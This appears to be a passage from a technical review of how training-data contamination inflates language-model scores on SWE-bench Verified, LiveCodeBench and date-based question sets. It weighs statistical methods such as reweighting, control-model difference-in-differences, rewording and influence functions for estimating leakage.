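Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025), in *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, ran a similar test in December 2025 with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They compared Verified with 500 issues from five other Python projects in a collection called BeetleBox, and with SWE-rebench issues from January and September 2025. Claude 3.5 scored as follows:

| Tasks | Issue only: all files | Issue only: at least one | With file list: all files | With file list: at least one |
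|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (500) | 65.0% | 72.8% | 76.0% | 83.6% |
| BeetleBox (500) | 12.2% | 43.0% | 21.0% | 68.6% |
| SWE-rebench, January 2025 (109) | 17.4% | 34.9% | 43.1% | 87.2% |
| SWE-rebench, September 2025 (50) | 12.0% | 34.0% | 28.0% | 74.0% |

Prathifkumar and colleagues emphasize the first column, where Claude scored more than five times as high on Verified as on BeetleBox. They argue that the task should be impossible without seeing any of the repository, so success suggests memory of the benchmark.

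Differences in the number of files per fix could explain much of that ratio. A model that names one correct file gets full credit if the fix changes only that file, but none if it changes three. On Verified, when Claude 3.5 found any of the files, it usually found all of them. On BeetleBox, it found them all in just over a quarter of such cases, which suggests that those fixes often involved several files. If finding at least one correct file earns credit, the ratio falls from 5.3 to 1.7. That measure has the opposite bias, because a fix with more files offers more chances to get one right. Comparing only fixes that change a single file would avoid both problems.

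The last column suggests another explanation. When given a list of files, Claude 3.5 did slightly better on the January 2025 issues than on Verified, even though those issues came after its April 2024 cutoff. Its main disadvantage on the new tasks was not knowing how the projects were laid out. Knowing a project's layout helps a model on Verified and may come from training data, but a model can know it without having seen the benchmark or the fixes.

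### Why OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores

In February 2026, OpenAI found that models could recall details more specific than a file name. It had GPT-5 question three models about each Verified task for up to 15 turns, changing its approach as it went. All three could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem description for at least some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, reproduced a code comment word for word, along with the four lines that a fix had removed.

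This is stronger evidence of contamination than any of the date comparisons, but it doesn't show how many points contamination added. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, often because the tests required something the issue never mentioned. If it solved all 31 only through leaked information, they would account for 6.2 points of its score. Contamination may have added less than that if some were good guesses, or more if leakage also helped on ordinary tasks.

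OpenAI gave two reasons for dropping the benchmark: contamination and tests that reject correct solutions. Such tests would be a problem even for a model that had never seen the tasks. They also make leaked information more useful, as in the Django task that required the `edit_only` parameter.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. The same questioning found fewer and milder cases of recall on that benchmark, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word. Differences in the mix of tasks also confound this comparison. SWE-bench Pro concentrates on longer tasks, and a long fix is harder to reproduce in full than a two-line one, even if both appeared equally often in a model's training data.

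### What dates miss

A fix that predates the cutoff may still be missing from the training data. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) searched The Stack v2, a public collection of training code that runs to September 2023, and found all 12 SWE-bench repositories but only about 79% of the fixes in Verified. A model trained on it would have missed about a fifth of the fixes classed as exposed by date, which shrinks any score gap caused by contamination.

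Wu and colleagues test for exposure in two steps. They first test whether a model can complete unusual code that recurs in a repository, which would suggest that the repository was in its training data. They then check whether each fix was still in the repository's code at the model's cutoff, since model developers usually train on recent copies. On SWE-bench Verified, every closed model they analysed appeared to have been trained on all 12 repositories, so whether a task counted as contaminated depended on the second step.

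They compare each model's score on all tasks with its score on the unflagged ones. Comparing flagged and unflagged tasks directly is clearer. Verified's difficulty ratings divide tasks into four groups by how long a programmer would need, which makes it possible to reweight the flagged tasks to match the unflagged mix.

| Model | Flagged | Flagged, reweighted | Unflagged | Gap before reweighting | Gap after |
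|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 25.8% | 22.4% | 12.9% | 12.9 points | 9.5 points |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 80.4% | 76.3% | 70.1% | 10.3 points | 6.2 points |
| GPT-5 | 74.9% | 71.1% | 64.4% | 10.5 points | 6.7 points |
| Doubao-Seed | 81.0% | 78.3% | 74.7% | 6.3 points | 3.6 points |

Differences in difficulty explain between a quarter and two-fifths of the gaps. The standard errors are about four points, so only GPT-4's remaining gap is clearly larger than chance would produce. Even that gap may not all come from leakage, because the unflagged fixes are mostly ones that later developers removed or rewrote, and code that changes so often may be harder to repair.

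A repository created after the cutoff can still contain code that a model already knows. To test the first step, Wu and colleagues added 100 Python and 100 Java repositories created after September 2023, which models trained on The Stack v2 could not have seen. A 5% false-alarm rate would flag about five in each hundred, but the actual share ranged from none to 30%, depending on the model and the benchmark. About 90% of the false alarms came from new repositories that reused older code. A fix for a new issue could also be familiar to a model if it was copied from an older project.

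Evaluators can avoid relying on dates by creating the faults themselves. *ROBODX* (Dan, 2026) inserted faults into working navigation software for a simulated robot. Nobody had published fixes for these faults, but a model that had memorized the original code could restore it. There is little sign that Claude Opus 5.5 did so. On 50 tasks with two faults each, 49 of its repairs made the robot drive correctly, but 32 of those left a fault in the code. Of the remaining faults, 18 were settings whose correct values were missing from the documentation but could have been recalled from the original code. However, the instructions called for minimal fixes, so Opus may have left these settings alone because they caused no visible problem.

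## LiveCodeBench: using other models to measure changing difficulty

Grouping tasks by repository, length or difficulty corrects only for differences that somebody has recorded. An evaluator can try to account for unrecorded differences by running a second model on the same tasks. If the newer tasks are harder, the second model should do worse on them too, and the evaluator can subtract its drop in score from that of the model being tested. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) applies this method to LiveCodeBench, a collection of dated programming-contest problems.

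### Problems with dates

*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) collects problems from regular programming contests on the websites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces. Each problem carries the date of its contest, so an evaluator can score a model on problems from any range of dates. For a new model, Jain and colleagues use only problems published after the model's training cutoff, or after its release if the developer gives no cutoff.

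The model reads a problem and writes a Python program. The score, called pass@1, is the share of programs that pass every test, with ten attempts per problem. This is stricter than the pass rate in Roberts and colleagues' study of Codeforces, which gave partial credit.

The LiveCodeBench paper covers 511 problems from May 2023 to May 2024: 267 from AtCoder, 235 from LeetCode and only 9 from Codeforces. The version that Zhang and Stadie analysed has 1,055 problems and runs to April 2025. According to systems-analysis.ru, it was still the latest public release in July 2026. All its problems therefore predate Claude Opus 5's May 2026 training cutoff, so they can't be used to compare the model's scores before and after it.

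### The drops on LeetCode

Jain and colleagues reported sharp drops for three models and read them as signs of likely contamination:

- **DeepSeek's 33-billion-parameter coding model** did much worse on LeetCode problems published after August 2023, shortly before its release. The base version, which had not yet learned to follow instructions, fell from about 60% on May's LeetCode problems to about 0% on September's.
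- **GPT-4o** did worse on LeetCode problems from November 2023 onwards, just after its cutoff.
- **Codestral**, a coding model from the French company Mistral, scored 36.5% on problems from May 2023 to January 2024 and 28.3% on later ones.

The drops occurred mainly on LeetCode. On AtCoder, scores stayed fairly level from month to month, except possibly in May and June 2023. Leakage would explain this difference if LeetCode solutions were more common in the training data than AtCoder solutions.

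The tests also differed between the sites. Jain and colleagues used AtCoder's hidden tests, which the site makes available. LeetCode's are not available, so they had GPT-4 Turbo write programs that generate test inputs. For some recent LeetCode problems, they also added tests that earlier submissions to the site had failed. These added tests make a problem harder for every model to pass, whether or not the problem leaked into its training data.

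The scores of other models are better evidence. Harder problems or stricter tests should have lowered their scores too, but GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Pro, Mistral Large and the Claude 3 models showed no drastic changes over the same months. However, Jain and colleagues compared the monthly curves by eye, and LeetCode supplied only about 18 problems a month. The fall in the score of DeepSeek's base model is far too large to be chance. GPT-4o's drop is smaller, so ruling out chance requires a calculation. Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) later removed that drop in *Test of Time* by having another model reword the problems.

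### How the mix of problems moves the average

GPT-4o solved 88.3% of the easy problems, 33.2% of the medium ones and 4.2% of the hard ones. Replacing ten easy problems in every hundred with hard ones would lower its average by 8.4 points, a drop that could be mistaken for evidence of leakage.

The total scores in Jain and colleagues' results avoid this problem because they are the simple average of the scores on the three difficulty levels, so each level gets a third of the weight however many problems it has. This is a kind of reweighting that uses fixed weights instead of the mix from one side of the cutoff. GPT-4o's total score is 41.9%, but counting every problem equally would give it 45.6% on the 349 problems from September 2023 onwards.

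The published counts also show whether the mix changed at the date of DeepSeek's drop:

| Period | Problems | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May–August 2023 | 162 | 35% | 43% | 22% |
| September 2023–May 2024 | 349 | 36% | 39% | 25% |

DeepSeek's scores on the three difficulty levels (55.6%, 9.0% and 0.7%) average 23.6% when weighted by either mix. Changes in the mix of difficulty labels therefore explain none of its drop, at least when the three sites are combined.

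But difficulty labels are coarse. Zhang and Stadie note that later contests are harder, and a medium problem from 2025 may be harder than one from 2023. The labels also wouldn't show that a problem had stricter tests.

### Subtracting another model's gap

A control model can measure such changes without anyone having to name them. In this invented example, both models attempt the same problems:

| | Older problems | Newer problems | Raw gap |
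|---|---|---|---|
| Tested model | 50% | 35% | 15 points |
| Control model | 80% | 74% | 6 points |
| Excess gap | | | 9 points |

The evaluator first calculates each model's raw gap, which is 15 points for the tested model and 6 points for the control. The evaluator uses the control's gap to estimate how much harder the newer problems are, because the date being tested is the tested model's cutoff and not the control's. Subtracting 6 from 15 leaves an excess gap of 9 points, which is the estimate of leakage. Economists use this method, called difference-in-differences, to study new laws, with a region that did not change its law as the control.

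As in the first section, the tested model's raw gap is L + D, where L is leakage and D is the gap without leakage. If the control's gap without leakage is also D, subtracting it leaves L. This requires D to be the same for both models, but it no longer has to be zero. Zhang and Stadie prove that one model's scores are not enough to separate leakage from other causes, and the control supplies the missing information.

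The control does not have to be as good as the tested model, because the calculation uses only changes in the scores. But the result depends on whether those changes are measured in percentage points or in odds. In the example, the control's fall from 80% to 74% multiplies its odds of success by about 0.71. If the harder problems had the same effect on the tested model's odds, its score without leakage would have fallen from 43.1% to 35%. The leakage estimate would then be 6.9 points instead of 9. Neither scale is obviously right, so when the two models have very different scores, the estimate remains uncertain by a few points even with unlimited problems.

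### Why the control may have seen every problem

Zhang and Stadie used Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 as controls. They list both models as having 2025 cutoffs, so both could have trained on all the problems around the dates being tested. The more obvious choice of control would be a model that has seen none of the problems.

This can work because leakage that is equal on both sides of the tested date cancels out. Suppose recall adds 10 points to the control's score in both periods of the example. Without leakage, it would have scored 70% and 64%, still a 6-point gap. The control is misleading only if its own leakage changes at the tested date. For a model with a 2025 cutoff, leakage should not change in October 2023, since problems from both September and November were public long before its training ended.

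The control may still recall more solutions to older problems, because those solutions have had more time to spread across the web. Even if this effect is gradual, it would widen the control's gap between older and newer problems, and subtracting that gap would hide some of the tested model's leakage.

The control's score must also still depend on how hard the problems are. A model that had memorized every solution would score 100% on problems from both before and after the cutoff, so its gap of zero wouldn't show whether the problems had become harder. A control can therefore have some leakage, but it must still work out enough of the problems for its score to fall when they get harder.

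### GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Zhang and Stadie used the pass@1 results that LiveCodeBench publishes for each problem instead of running the models again. For each date, they compared problems from the 160 days before it with those from the 160 days after. For GPT-4o's October 2023 cutoff, this gave about 207 older problems and 194 newer ones. They averaged the controls' scores and subtracted the controls' gap from the model's to get the excess gap. They then repeated the calculation at placebo cutoffs, dates that were not the model's cutoff, where the excess gap should be close to zero.

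| Date tested | GPT-4o, excess gap | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, excess gap |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | **+9.0 points (its cutoff)** | +1.7 |
| April 2024 | −5.0 | **+9.5 points (its cutoff)** |
| May 2024 | −4.8 | +6.9 |
| July 2024 | −5.6 | −1.4 |
| September 2024 | −0.6 | −1.9 |
| December 2024 | −2.9 | +12.8 |

Only the two results at the models' own cutoffs are statistically significant. Permutation tests that reshuffle the dates give p = 0.023 for GPT-4o and p = 0.017 for Claude.

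The largest number in the table is nevertheless a placebo result, Claude's 12.8 points at December 2024. Zhang and Stadie treat it as noise because the 160 days after that date run past the end of the available data. Its confidence interval is five times as wide as the others and includes zero. That is a good reason to discount it, but setting a rule in advance, such as a minimum number of problems on each side of the date, would have been better than explaining the result afterwards.

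The placebo tests also share problems with the other tests, so their results aren't fully independent. Claude's 6.9-point gap at May 2024 comes largely from the same problems as its April gap, so part of the April gap should reappear in May. For GPT-4o, most of the newer problems in the October test are the older problems in the April test. If GPT-4o did unusually badly on those problems for some reason other than leakage, its October gap would be positive and its April gap negative, as they are in the table (+9.0 and −5.0). Leakage alone would give an April gap of about zero, though chance could also explain the −5.0.

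Claude's result at October 2023 is more reassuring. Claude could have been trained on problems from both before and after that date, so it is another possible control for GPT-4o. Using Claude instead of the 2025 models would reduce GPT-4o's excess gap from 9.0 to about 7.3 points.

### How firm are the nine points?

The uncertainty remains large even with 400 problems. After Zhang and Stadie adjusted for difficulty level, the 95% interval for GPT-4o ran from 1.5 to 16.6 points, which implies a standard error of about 3.9. The minimum detectable effect is therefore about 11 points, more than either model's estimated leakage. Estimates that barely reach significance also tend to be too high.

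GPT-4o's estimate varies only between 8.4 and 10.0 points for periods of 100 to 300 days on each side of the cutoff, although it is significant only at 160 days or more. But LiveCodeBench starts in May 2023, so periods longer than about six months add only newer problems, and this check provides little evidence about whether the older problems are typical.

Zhang and Stadie also looked for a jump in the controls' scores. They estimated a change of −1.0 points at October 2023, with an interval from −9.3 to +7.7, and −6.3 points at April 2024, with an interval from −18.0 to +4.0. Both intervals include zero, but they are too wide to rule out a jump about as large as the leakage being measured, especially at Claude's cutoff.

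Sources also disagree about one control's cutoff. Zhang and colleagues give October 2023 for the original DeepSeek-R1 and July 2024 for a later version, R1-0528. If the control was the original, it has the same cutoff as GPT-4o, and its leakage would cancel some of GPT-4o's. As expected in that case, the result is smaller with DeepSeek as the only control (8.6 points) than with Gemini (9.4 points), but such a small difference could easily be chance. The disagreement therefore does not undermine the finding for GPT-4o.

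The estimate is larger when the control is the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which can't have trained on any of the problems because its cutoff is in 2021, before they existed. With this control, the excess gaps are 14.5 to 16.8 points. Zhang and Stadie reject these figures because GPT-4's quarterly scores rise and fall differently from GPT-4o's, with a correlation of only 0.36 to 0.39.

They describe this as a weak-control problem. Suppose harder problems reduce a strong model's score from 50% to 40% and a weak model's from 12% to 10%. The strong model's score falls 8 points more even if nothing leaked, because the weak model's score had little room to fall. But GPT-4 was not especially weak on LiveCodeBench, scoring 33.9% in Jain and colleagues' results, compared with 41.9% for GPT-4o. Zhang and Stadie do not report the same correlation for Gemini and DeepSeek-R1, so readers cannot tell how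 much better those controls match GPT-4o.

GPT-4o has a positive excess gap with every control, so the claim that some leakage occurred is more credible than any particular estimate of its size. Zhang and Stadie also extended the trend in GPT-4o's newer scores backwards to estimate what its older scores would have been without leakage. The correction ranged from −10.5 to +17.2 points, depending on the shape of the trend and the period they used. They therefore report a jump at the cutoff but do not subtract it from GPT-4o's overall score.

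### Models with 2024 cutoffs

In an appendix, Zhang and Stadie extended the test to four later models, using DeepSeek-V3.2 and MiniMax-M1 as controls. They generated one program per problem themselves and graded it against LiveCodeBench's tests. On programs with published results, their grader agreed with the official verdict 98.3% of the time.

| Model | Its cutoff | Excess gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
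| GPT-5 mini | May 2024 | +0.5 points | −5.8 to +7.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3, March 2025 version | July 2024 | +5.1 points | −1.3 to +11.5 |
| GPT-5 | September 2024 | −11.9 points | −18.5 to −5.1 |
| Kimi K2, September 2025 version | December 2024 | −0.2 points | −7.8 to +7.5 |

The results for GPT-5 mini and Kimi K2 show no sign of leakage at the cutoff, but the intervals don't rule out about seven points of it. DeepSeek-V3's result is borderline, with a permutation p of 0.050. Its significant gaps were at two placebo cutoffs, 7.9 points at April 2024 and 10.3 at May 2024, and significant results at placebo cutoffs normally suggest a problem with the method. Zhang and Stadie suggest that solutions from that spring's contests might have entered the model's training data unevenly, but they do not claim to have detected leakage. A mismatch between DeepSeek-V3 and the controls would explain the result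 equally well.

GPT-5's negative excess gap is the most serious problem, because leakage into GPT-5 cannot cause it. The controls' scores improved more than GPT-5's on problems published after September 2024, which violates the assumption that changes in the problems affect all the models equally. The resulting error may be as large as 11.9 points, more than the estimated leakage for GPT-4o or Claude. A mismatch in the other direction would have looked like strong evidence of leakage.

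Zhang and Stadie attribute the failure to differences in how recent reasoning models respond to newer problems. The earlier tests may have a similar weakness, because they compared GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with later models trained to reason at length before answering. The main defence of those two results is that the excess gaps were significant only at each model's own cutoff, whereas a steady difference in trend should produce them at many dates.

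### Combining a control with reweighting

Reweighting misses changes that nobody has labelled, such as LeetCode's stricter tests. A control model can correct for them, but only if they affect both models about equally. Neither method removes a recency effect that is specific to the tested model. Contest problems rarely depend on current events, so this effect is probably a small concern for LiveCodeBench.

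Reweighting is still necessary with a control, even though both models attempt the same problems. Suppose again that ten in every hundred problems change from easy to hard. GPT-4o would lose 8.4 points, while a stronger control that solves 98% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones would lose 3.8. The excess gap would be 4.6 points, although neither model's score had changed on either kind of problem.

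Zhang and Stadie's conditions for estimating leakage across all the older tasks deal with this by requiring the same mix of questions throughout. The evaluator gives both models' scores, before and after the cutoff, the mix of the tested model's pre-cutoff tasks, and only then subtracts:

adjusted excess gap = sum over strata of (share of pre-cutoff tasks) × (tested model's gap in the stratum − control's gap in the stratum)

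In the example, every gap within a stratum is zero, so the false 4.6 points disappear. The control then has to account only for changes within each stratum.

Zhang and Stadie want to know how much leakage raised the average on the older tasks, so they weight the newer tasks to match the older mix. Yang and colleagues weighted in the opposite direction for SWE-bench Multimodal. Matching the older mix requires common support, meaning newer tasks in every stratum that contains older ones, and SWE-bench Multimodal did not meet this condition. LiveCodeBench has two main sites and three difficulty levels, which leaves about 30 problems per combination on each side of GPT-4o's cutoff.

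Zhang and Stadie's check by difficulty level comes closest to this combined method. It barely changes GPT-4o's excess gap, from 9.0 points to 8.9. Claude's falls from 9.5 to 7.9, and its interval, −0.2 to 15.6, just includes zero, so the gap is no longer statistically significant.

Splitting the problems by site as well would test for leakage more strictly. Jain and colleagues found GPT-4o's drop mainly on LeetCode, which supplied 46% of their problems. If LeetCode had the same share here and accounted for the entire 9-point gap, the gap should be about 20 points on LeetCode and almost zero on AtCoder.

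## Questions made from dated documents: how wording changes the gap

Contest sites write their own problems, so an evaluator who compares old and new ones must correct for whatever the sites changed. Evaluators can instead write their own questions by applying one procedure to documents from every period, which keeps the type of question the same before and after the cutoff. Studies that did this still got opposite results, sometimes from the same documents, and differences in how they worded the questions seem to be a large part of the reason.

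### AntiLeakBench: questions about facts that changed

*AntiLeakBench* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) builds questions from Wikidata, a public database that stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, often with start and end dates. For example, when Lionel Messi moved from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami, the object of his "member of sports team" relation changed. The software finds such changes and fills in a fixed template, in this case to ask which team Messi plays for. It also attaches a Wikipedia article that contains the answer, in a version from after the change.

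The models could therefore read the answer in the article, which the instructions told them to use. Memory could still help a model that read carelessly. The researchers tested 12 models on 1,090 single-fact questions about changes in 2022 and 819 about changes between May 2023 and August 2024.

Most models did worse on questions about changes after their cutoffs. Vicuna 7B answered 66.8% of all the single-fact questions exactly right, and its accuracy began to decline near its September 2022 cutoff. GPT-4o mini answered 78.5% exactly right, and its accuracy held steady until its October 2023 cutoff and then declined. In a multiple-choice version, Mistral Nemo's accuracy fell from 91.0% to 85.5%. The 819 later questions average about 55 a month, so if each of those two percentages covered three months of questions, the 5.5-point drop would have a standard error of about 3.5 points.

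Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination inflated the scores on older facts. The multiple-choice results point to a second cause. One of the four options was always the outdated answer, and Mistral Nemo's choice of it rose from 6.4% to 13.3%, which more than accounts for the loss of correct answers. On questions from after the cutoff, the article contradicts what the model learned in training, and the model sometimes gives the outdated answer. A model with no information about Messi might do better than one that learned he plays in Paris. The post-cutoff average therefore underestimates skill without memory, and the gap overstates how much leakage helped.

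Some models' scores began to fall before their cutoffs. Wu and colleagues think this is because training data contain less about the last months before a cutoff, since news articles and Wikipedia pages about an event keep accumulating after it happens. If so, the oldest facts are learned best, and a split at the official cutoff puts some barely covered facts on the "seen" side, which shrinks the gap.

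The mix of subjects can also change under a fixed procedure. Football transfers cluster in the summer and in January, so the share of sports questions can vary from month to month. An evaluator could correct for this by reweighting the questions by relation.

### Theorems and blanks from the same papers

Research papers also have dates. For *RealMath*, Zhang, Petrui and colleagues (2025) used a language model to pick out theorems with a single exact answer and turn each into a question. For example, a theorem giving a formula for the number of certain permutations becomes a request for that formula. The tested model also gets the part of the paper before the theorem.

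GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 405B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet all did better on questions from 2025 papers, published after their cutoffs, than on questions from 2022 papers. The researchers suggested a recency effect, in which the models knew recent research topics better. They thought it unlikely that mathematics had become much easier.

A different team, Zhang and colleagues, repeated the exercise on a larger scale in *Test of Time*. They collected 20,277 mathematics and physics papers posted to arXiv between May 2023 and June 2025. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote questions from the theorems, GPT-4.1 removed trivial and duplicate questions, and people rejected 47 of the remaining 1,690. The final 1,643 questions came from 1,098 papers, and each needed more than five steps of reasoning.

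The researchers also made fill-in-the-blank (cloze) questions from 400 of the papers. For each paper, o4-mini removed five meaningful terms from the abstract, and the tested model had to restore them. A second copy of o4-mini graded the answers and agreed with human graders 94% of the time.

The table gives the average scores before and after each model's cutoff, with the raw gap in brackets. A negative gap means the model did better on the newer papers.

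| Model | Cutoff | Theorem questions, mathematics | Theorem questions, physics | Fill-in-the-blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Oct 2023 | 32.8%, 35.0% (−2.2) | 21.1%, 22.7% (−1.6) | not tested |
| o3-mini | Oct 2023 | 49.1%, 45.6% (+3.5) | 31.3%, 36.2% (−4.9) | not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Dec 2023 | 24.4%, 19.2% (+5.2) | 15.1%, 15.5% (−0.4) | not tested |
| o4-mini | June 2024 | 48.8%, 50.4% (−1.6) | 36.8%, 40.5% (−3.7) | 49.7%, 49.0% (+0.7) |
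| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | July 2024 | 33.0%, 35.8% (−2.8) | 21.8%, 26.2% (−4.4) | not tested |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Aug 2024 | 27.9%, 29.4% (−1.5) | 21.6%, 26.7% (−5.1) | 40.0%, 37.7% (+2.3) |
| Llama 4 Scout | Aug 2024 | 19.2%, 23.3% (−4.1) | 14.3%, 16.8% (−2.5) | 34.2%, 32.7% (+1.5) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Jan 2025 | 39.3%, 42.4% (−3.1) | 33.3%, 39.2% (−5.9) | not tested |

On the theorem questions, 14 of the 16 scores rose after the cutoff. The average rise was 2.2 points, with a 95% interval from 0.6 to 3.8, but that interval is too narrow because it treats the 16 results as independent when all eight models answered the same questions. Most of the rise comes from physics, where every model scored higher. All eight physics scores would also rise together if the later papers produced easier questions, a possibility Zhang and colleagues mention. Each individual gap has a standard error of roughly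 three to four points, so a few points of leakage could go unnoticed in any one model.

The fill-in-the-blank scores fell instead. The declines for the three models in the table are small enough that chance could explain them, because 400 papers with five blanks each give a standard error of at least two points. The declines were larger when the researchers made blanks from the abstracts of the *RealMath* papers. GPT-4o mini fell from 33.9% on the 2022 papers to 30.0% on the 2025 ones, Llama 3.1 405B from 48.1% to 42.9%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 45.1% to 41.5%. The same three models had done better on theorem questions from the 2025 papers, so an evaluator would have suspected leakage from the blanks alone but not from the theorem questions alone.

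### Rewording contest problems and news questions

Zhang and colleagues tested whether rewording alone could remove a gap. They used LiveCodeBench, whose dated contest problems had shown a drop for GPT-4o after its cutoff, and had o4-mini rewrite 400 problems from May 2023 to March 2024. The rewrites changed the story, the names and the test values but kept the solution method. For example, a problem about an array of numbers might become one about a list of weights, and parentheses might become square brackets.

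On the rewritten problems, the monthly scores of GPT-4o and GPT-4 no longer showed a clear decline after the cutoff. Zhang and colleagues show this in a pair of curves but don't report average scores before and after the cutoff. With 400 problems, the standard error of the gap is about five points, so the curves are better evidence of a large change in the gap than of a gap of exactly zero.

They got a weaker result with multiple-choice questions about events listed on Wikipedia's current-events pages, where o4-mini reworded the question but left the options alone. The raw gaps changed as follows:

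| Model | Original wording | Reworded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.7 points | 0.6 points |
| GPT-4 | 1.0 points | −2.8 points |
| GPT-4o mini | 7.6 points | 5.0 points |

About two-thirds of GPT-4o mini's gap remained after rewording. That makes sense, because rewording a question about an election doesn't change who won. A model that has learned the fact can answer however the question is worded, whereas a model that has learned to link a program to the text of its problem may not recognize the problem when it is retold as a new story. How much contamination rewording hides therefore depends on what the model memorized.

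### Tracing answers back to their source

Zhang and colleagues then used OLMo 2 7B, whose training data is public, for a closer look. They picked 40 papers that they knew the model had trained on and made one fill-in-the-blank question and one theorem question from each.

They then used influence functions, which estimate how a model's answer would change if one training document had counted slightly more. Training on a document pushes the model's internal numbers, its weights, in some direction. Another direction would make the correct answer to a question more likely. If the two directions agree, the document has a high influence on that answer. The calculation also allows for some weights being more sensitive than others:

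influence ≈ −(gradient of the answer's log probability) × (curvature)⁻¹ × (gradient of the document's training loss)

A gradient gives the direction and rate of change for each weight, and the curvature term adjusts for sensitivity. For each question, the researchers ranked 10,000 training documents, including the 40 papers, by influence.

| Where the source paper ranked | Fill-in-the-blank | Theorem question |
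|---|---|---|
| First | 31 of 40 (77.5%) | 7 of 40 (17.5%) |
| In the top three | 40 of 40 (100%) | 10 of 40 (25%) |

The difference is far too large to be due to chance, even with only 40 papers. But the right paper also ranked first in seven of the 40 cases, and a random ranking would put it first only once in 10,000 tries, so some theorem questions evidently still depend on their source.

Zhang and colleagues interpret the high ranks for the fill-in-the-blank questions as clear recall. But the ranks may be high partly because each question repeats most of the abstract, so its text closely resembles the training document whether or not the model can supply the missing words. A high rank also doesn't mean that OLMo answered correctly. All 40 papers were in the training data, so the analysis has no post-cutoff papers and cannot show how recall affects a gap. It does support the narrower claim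 that a question made from a training document can show little trace of that document.

### What a flat profile means

An early version of the study, *Beyond Memorization* (2025), treated the steady scores on theorem questions as evidence that such questions resist contamination. In the version published in 2026, however, Zhang and colleagues write that they do not take a lack of decline to mean there is no contamination, and they advise evaluators to check the date comparison against other methods.

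A flat profile fits at least three situations. The model may never have seen the documents. It may have seen them but can't use what it remembers, because the question is too different from the original text. Or recall may raise the older scores while easier questions raise the newer ones by the same amount. In the second case the score is a fair measure of skill, since leakage adds nothing to it. But the same model's score on the original wording could still be inflated, so a flat profile on one wording doesn't rule out inflated scores on others.

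The procedure for making questions can also flatten the profile. GPT-4.1 removed questions that it judged trivial. If it judged some questions trivial because it had been trained on the source papers, it would have removed questions about well-known results, mainly from older papers. The answers to those questions are also the most likely to be in other models' training data.

*ResearchBench* (2025), a benchmark of scientific-discovery tasks built from 2024 papers, reports that scores on papers published after July 2024 are very close to scores on all the 2024 papers, and concludes from this that its method effectively avoids contamination. This comparison is weaker than one between earlier and later papers, because the full set includes the later ones. If half the papers were published after July and the model scored 10 points lower on them than on the earlier ones, the two reported averages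 would differ by only 5 points.

### Did rewording change more than memory?

The drop in scores after rewording might have nothing to do with recall, since a rewritten problem may be harder, vaguer or wrong. Comparing theorem questions with fill-in-the-blank questions cannot isolate the effect of wording either, because they differ in much more than wording. A theorem question requires several steps of reasoning and a formula that may appear once in the body of a paper, while a fill-in-the-blank question requires a term from the abstract, which many websites copy. Even a decline on the fill-in-the-blank questions need not come from recall of the abstract, since a model may just be worse at guessing the vocabulary of newer research.

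The contest problems make a better test, because rewriting them doesn't change the solution. Errors in rewriting can't easily explain why a gap disappears. Suppose a model scores 50% on older problems and 40% on newer ones, and rewriting ruins a fifth of the problems in each group. Its scores fall to 40% and 32%, so the gap only shrinks from 10 points to 8. To remove the gap, rewriting must hurt the older problems more than the newer ones, as it would if the model had memorized the older ones.

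The rewording experiment that helped to date Claude Sonnet 4.5's cutoff measured the effect of wording directly. Xue and colleagues ran it on two batches of LiveCodeBench problems while building a code-search benchmark. OpenAI's o1 reworded the problems, people checked that the meaning was the same, and programs that passed the original tests still had to pass the new ones. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote one program in each of five languages for each version of every problem. Both models have a stated knowledge cutoff of January 2025, which is roughly when the first batch ends and the second begins.

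| Model | Problems from | Original | Reworded | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Sept 2024–Jan 2025 | 42.6% | 34.0% | 8.6 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Jan–Apr 2025 | 37.6% | 31.1% | 6.5 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Sept 2024–Jan 2025 | 34.7% | 22.4% | 12.3 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Jan–Apr 2025 | 28.5% | 30.3% | −1.7 points |

Claude's results on the newer batch suggest that rewriting does not make problems harder in general. But Gemini lost 6.5 points on the same batch, even though nearly all of its problems postdate Gemini's cutoff, and it lost points in all five languages. Xue and colleagues suggest that Gemini's training data ran up to the cutoff, but such data would cover only the first few weeks of the batch. Gemini may have trained on later material, or it may be sensitive to wording for reasons other than recall. If the second explanation is right, only the extra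 2.1 points it lost on the older batch would be evidence of leakage.

Xue and colleagues name two other possible influences. Rewriting may have cleared up vague problem statements, and checking the tests may have removed weak tests that let wrong programs pass. The same problems appear in all five languages, so the evidence comes from 167 older problems and 175 newer ones.

With Gemini as the control model, Claude's excess gap is only 1.2 points on the original wording (a raw gap of 6.2 for Claude minus 5.0 for Gemini) and −10.8 on the new wording (−7.9 minus 2.9). If rewording had only removed Claude's recall, and the two models otherwise found the batches equally hard, the excess on the new wording should be close to zero. Claude did much worse than that on the reworded older problems. Either those problems had always suited Claude less than Gemini and recall had masked this, or something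 else in the rewriting hurt Claude. The 12.3-point drop is therefore good evidence that Claude depends on the wording of the older problems, but it may overstate how many points came from memorized solutions.

### Equal subjects, unequal sensitivity

Reweighting by subject or repository doesn't change how much a model can gain from having seen a task. Within a subject, the effect of leakage is roughly:

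L = share of older tasks in the training data × points gained by recalling one

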